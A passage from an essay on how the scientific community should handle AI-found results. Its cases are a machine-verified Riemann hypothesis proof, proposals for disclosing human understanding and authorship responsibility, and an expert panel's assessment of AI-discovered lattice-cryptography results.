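The rule concerns publication. Tao does not say that people should doubt a verified theorem or avoid using it. He worries about proofs piling up faster than people can absorb them. The website that collects Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-generated submissions. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and in several cases the submitters have said they are not qualified to.

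By his own account, Alpöge could not have given the whole of such a talk on 20 November. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Tao reacted mildly to the Riemann proof, saying that it would take time to digest but that at least there was a human author to consult. Not every AI result has one. Since May, according to Kakaes, OpenAI has listed only itself as the author of its results, including the 722 manuscripts of October, so it is not obvious who would give the talk on them. A spokesperson's explanation for one paper was that it came from everyone at the company.

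Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, goes further, arguing that the label "Lean-verified" should not by itself count as conclusive validation of an announced result. This is sensible advice for a theorem like moonshine, whose statement depends on new definitions, but it applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, whose definition others had written and tested before the proof existed.

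### Criticism of the Riemann release

Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Off the Kuff reproduces much of the report, in which the remark comes shortly after Conrad spoke favourably of the rival proof by Masullo, his former doctoral student. Conrad spoke to the paper on the day of the announcement, before anyone had finished checking the code. He was criticizing Alpöge's conduct, and nothing in the report suggests that he thought the theorem was false.

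Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told Nature that what Alpöge had released was "garbled", and that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing anything. Other specialists agreed about the note, and one told Kakaes that the Lean formalization was the only reason to take it seriously. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University made a broader complaint, telling Quanta that mathematics, like the rest of science, asks "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all".

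Radziwiłł was right about the proof as released. James Maynard celebrated it but made much the same point, saying that basically no one had doubted the hypothesis and that mathematicians "really wanted to know why" it was true. A certificate confirms that a theorem is true, which is what experts need least when they already believe it.

Conrad's objection is harder to defend, because other people couldn't have started explaining the proof if Alpöge had kept the code to himself until he understood it. Rubinstein had a draft account online within two days of the release, and Sernau's team had a far shorter proof within five. Granville's version of the complaint is easier to defend, since a few weeks of writing might have saved many other people's time.

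The announcement also hurt Masullo, who released his manuscript before it was ready. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford, who made the manuscript public, later said that several people had used AI to find potential problems in it. If the problems are serious, Conrad's favourable reading of a human proof will have been less reliable than a machine's check of a proof that nobody understood.

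The Clay Mathematics Institute agrees with the critics about its prize, but not about the theorem. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic, but IBTimes Australia also quotes him as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification alone will not be enough to win the prize, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

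### Using a result before anyone can explain it

Other people welcome certified results even without an explanation. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who thinks that "Platonically inclined" mathematicians, meaning those who believe mathematical truths exist independently of people, should welcome AI's capacity to generate and confirm truths that people find useful. The essay argues against his view and calls for demonstrations instead of certificates. Nguyen's claim holds only to the extent that the value of mathematics lies in finding out what is true, whether or not anyone can understand it. Radziwiłł could accept that claim and reply that little of the value of mathematics lies there.

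Shalyt and colleagues suggest, only as a "provocative possibility", that waiting for understanding might slow discovery. But they point out that people might not even recognize an important discovery that AI systems could not explain to them, and they conclude that physics still needs explicit theories that experiments can refute.

Medicine has the clearest cases of useful results without explanations. Heidari and Mohseni note that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and still use lithium without fully understanding it either. Clinical trials had shown that the treatments worked. If an AI system found a drug that did equally well in trials, withholding it until someone could explain it would lead to avoidable deaths.

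Whether to act also depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a result gains *G* if it is true and loses *L* if it is false. Acting pays on average when the probability *p* that the result is true satisfies

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, *p* only needs to be above 50%. If it would do 99 times as much harm, *p* must be above 99%. The formula doesn't include understanding, but understanding can change the numbers that go into it. For example, doctors who know how a drug works may be able to predict which patients it will harm, and so reduce *L*.

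This is close to one of Heidari and Mohseni's own arguments. They say that a society that uses what it does not understand gives up some of its ability to anticipate and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems it relies on. They also admit that explaining a treatment that already works takes effort away from finding new ones.

### Recording what people understand

Heidari and Mohseni's paper, from October 2026, distinguishes *verified* findings, which the community has checked by methods it accepts, from *understood* ones, which its members can also explain, defend and contest. Both kinds may enter the scientific record. They propose four rules:

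1. A paper that reports an AI-found result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
3. Funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and universities give credit for it.
4. That work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that bear on what people should value or pursue.

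The second rule matters because readers can easily miss what a result depends on. Suppose a paper on prime numbers uses the Riemann hypothesis, a second paper uses the first, and a third uses the second. The third paper's argument may be clear, and its readers would have no reason to suspect that it relies in part on a theorem few people can explain.

An error in the Riemann proof would affect a great many papers, but it is very unlikely after so many checks. An AI system's unexplained recommendation about drug doses might affect fewer papers but be much more likely to be wrong. If funders follow the priority rule and weigh the harm from an error by its probability, they should fund work on explaining the dose recommendation first, even if mathematicians would much rather understand the theorem.

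Authors have an incentive to claim that they understand their results, and some will sincerely believe it when they don't. Heidari and Mohseni reply that reviewers can catch a false claim of understanding by asking questions, but can't observe whether a researcher chose a hypothesis before or after consulting a model. They therefore want to test understanding in oral examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, as universities and journals already do. This seems right, though it takes up the time of experts who already have too little.

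The proposal includes an exception for emergencies, in which researchers may delegate even the investigation and its interpretation to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically to suspend the usual requirement, researchers must disclose the suspension, and the results must have priority for explanation. A democratic decision may take longer than the emergency allows, so the exception would work best if people agreed on its terms in advance.

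Some institutions have already adopted rules like these. Kakaes reports that Hexagon, a new server for mathematics preprints, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the paper the contributor understands. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each submission to its 2027 edition. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it did this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference also limits authors to five submissions and allows both authors and reviewers to use AI.

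A video that nobody can interrupt is a weaker test than the talk Tao has in mind. An author could read a model's script aloud, like the student who recites the proof about √2. But the video still puts a face and a name to the claim, and most people would hesitate to record themselves explaining something they could not defend afterwards.

According to Blanchard and Capucci (2025), Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins, has proposed a rule that authors pair formal proofs with readable text and that human referees vet both. Tao, quoted in Chow (2025), says the rule would make authors supply the insight that people used to produce as a by-product of finding a proof.

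All these rules assume that a person will answer for the result. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, says that credit and responsibility belong to humans. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) takes the same view of science in general. It argues that AI agents cannot be morally responsible for their contributions, so the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what the agents did and respond to questions about the work. David Holmes, a co-author of the declaration, told Kakaes that authorship used to combine several roles, including having the idea, writing the text, being embarrassed by a mistake and answering questions. A model can now have the idea and write the text, but when nobody can yet explain a result, readers still need a person who will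 answer questions and be embarrassed by a mistake.

### The lattice cryptography panel

People who rely on a technical result often need an expert to explain what it means for a decision more than why it is true. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack, the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, and the proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

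A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the ones used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Lattice systems hide a secret so that an attacker must solve a hard problem about the grid to recover it. Cryptographers designed these systems to withstand quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use grids with extra structure. This structure makes the standards more efficient but might also help an attacker.

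The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when *n* is 256, *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* is 2⁶⁴, while 2ⁿ is 2²⁵⁶.

An engineer at a bank could have trusted the Lean proof completely and still not known what to do. The theorem concerns certain problems, but the bank's software uses particular standards and key sizes. A growth rate alone does not give the time needed to break a key. The engineer needed someone who understood both the theorem and the standards.

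A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to these new systems. A kernel could not have certified the forecast or the advice. The advice makes sense even if the attack does improve, because a known quantum algorithm already breaks the older systems that most organizations would otherwise keep.

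The engineer could use Goldman's list to judge the panel. Its members had relevant expertise, and on 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said that it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST's agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than an unconnected body's, because NIST issued those standards, but a wrong assurance would badly damage its reputation. The Lean proofs also helped, because they let the panel concentrate on what the theorems implied.

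Panels like this depend on a supply of people who know the subject in depth. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that funders may conclude from automated proof and checking that they no longer need to pay for human comprehension. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who fears that people who would have taken a doctorate and become custodians of the subject will no longer want to. If there were a shortage of cryptographers, the bank's engineer would have no one to ask, even though the Lean proofs would be no less certain.

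That same week, the public had much less information about another set of findings. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Secrecy may be justified, since publication could help attackers. But outsiders cannot run a checker on an unpublished proof or ask an independent panel to read it, so they have to trust the companies and governments involved.
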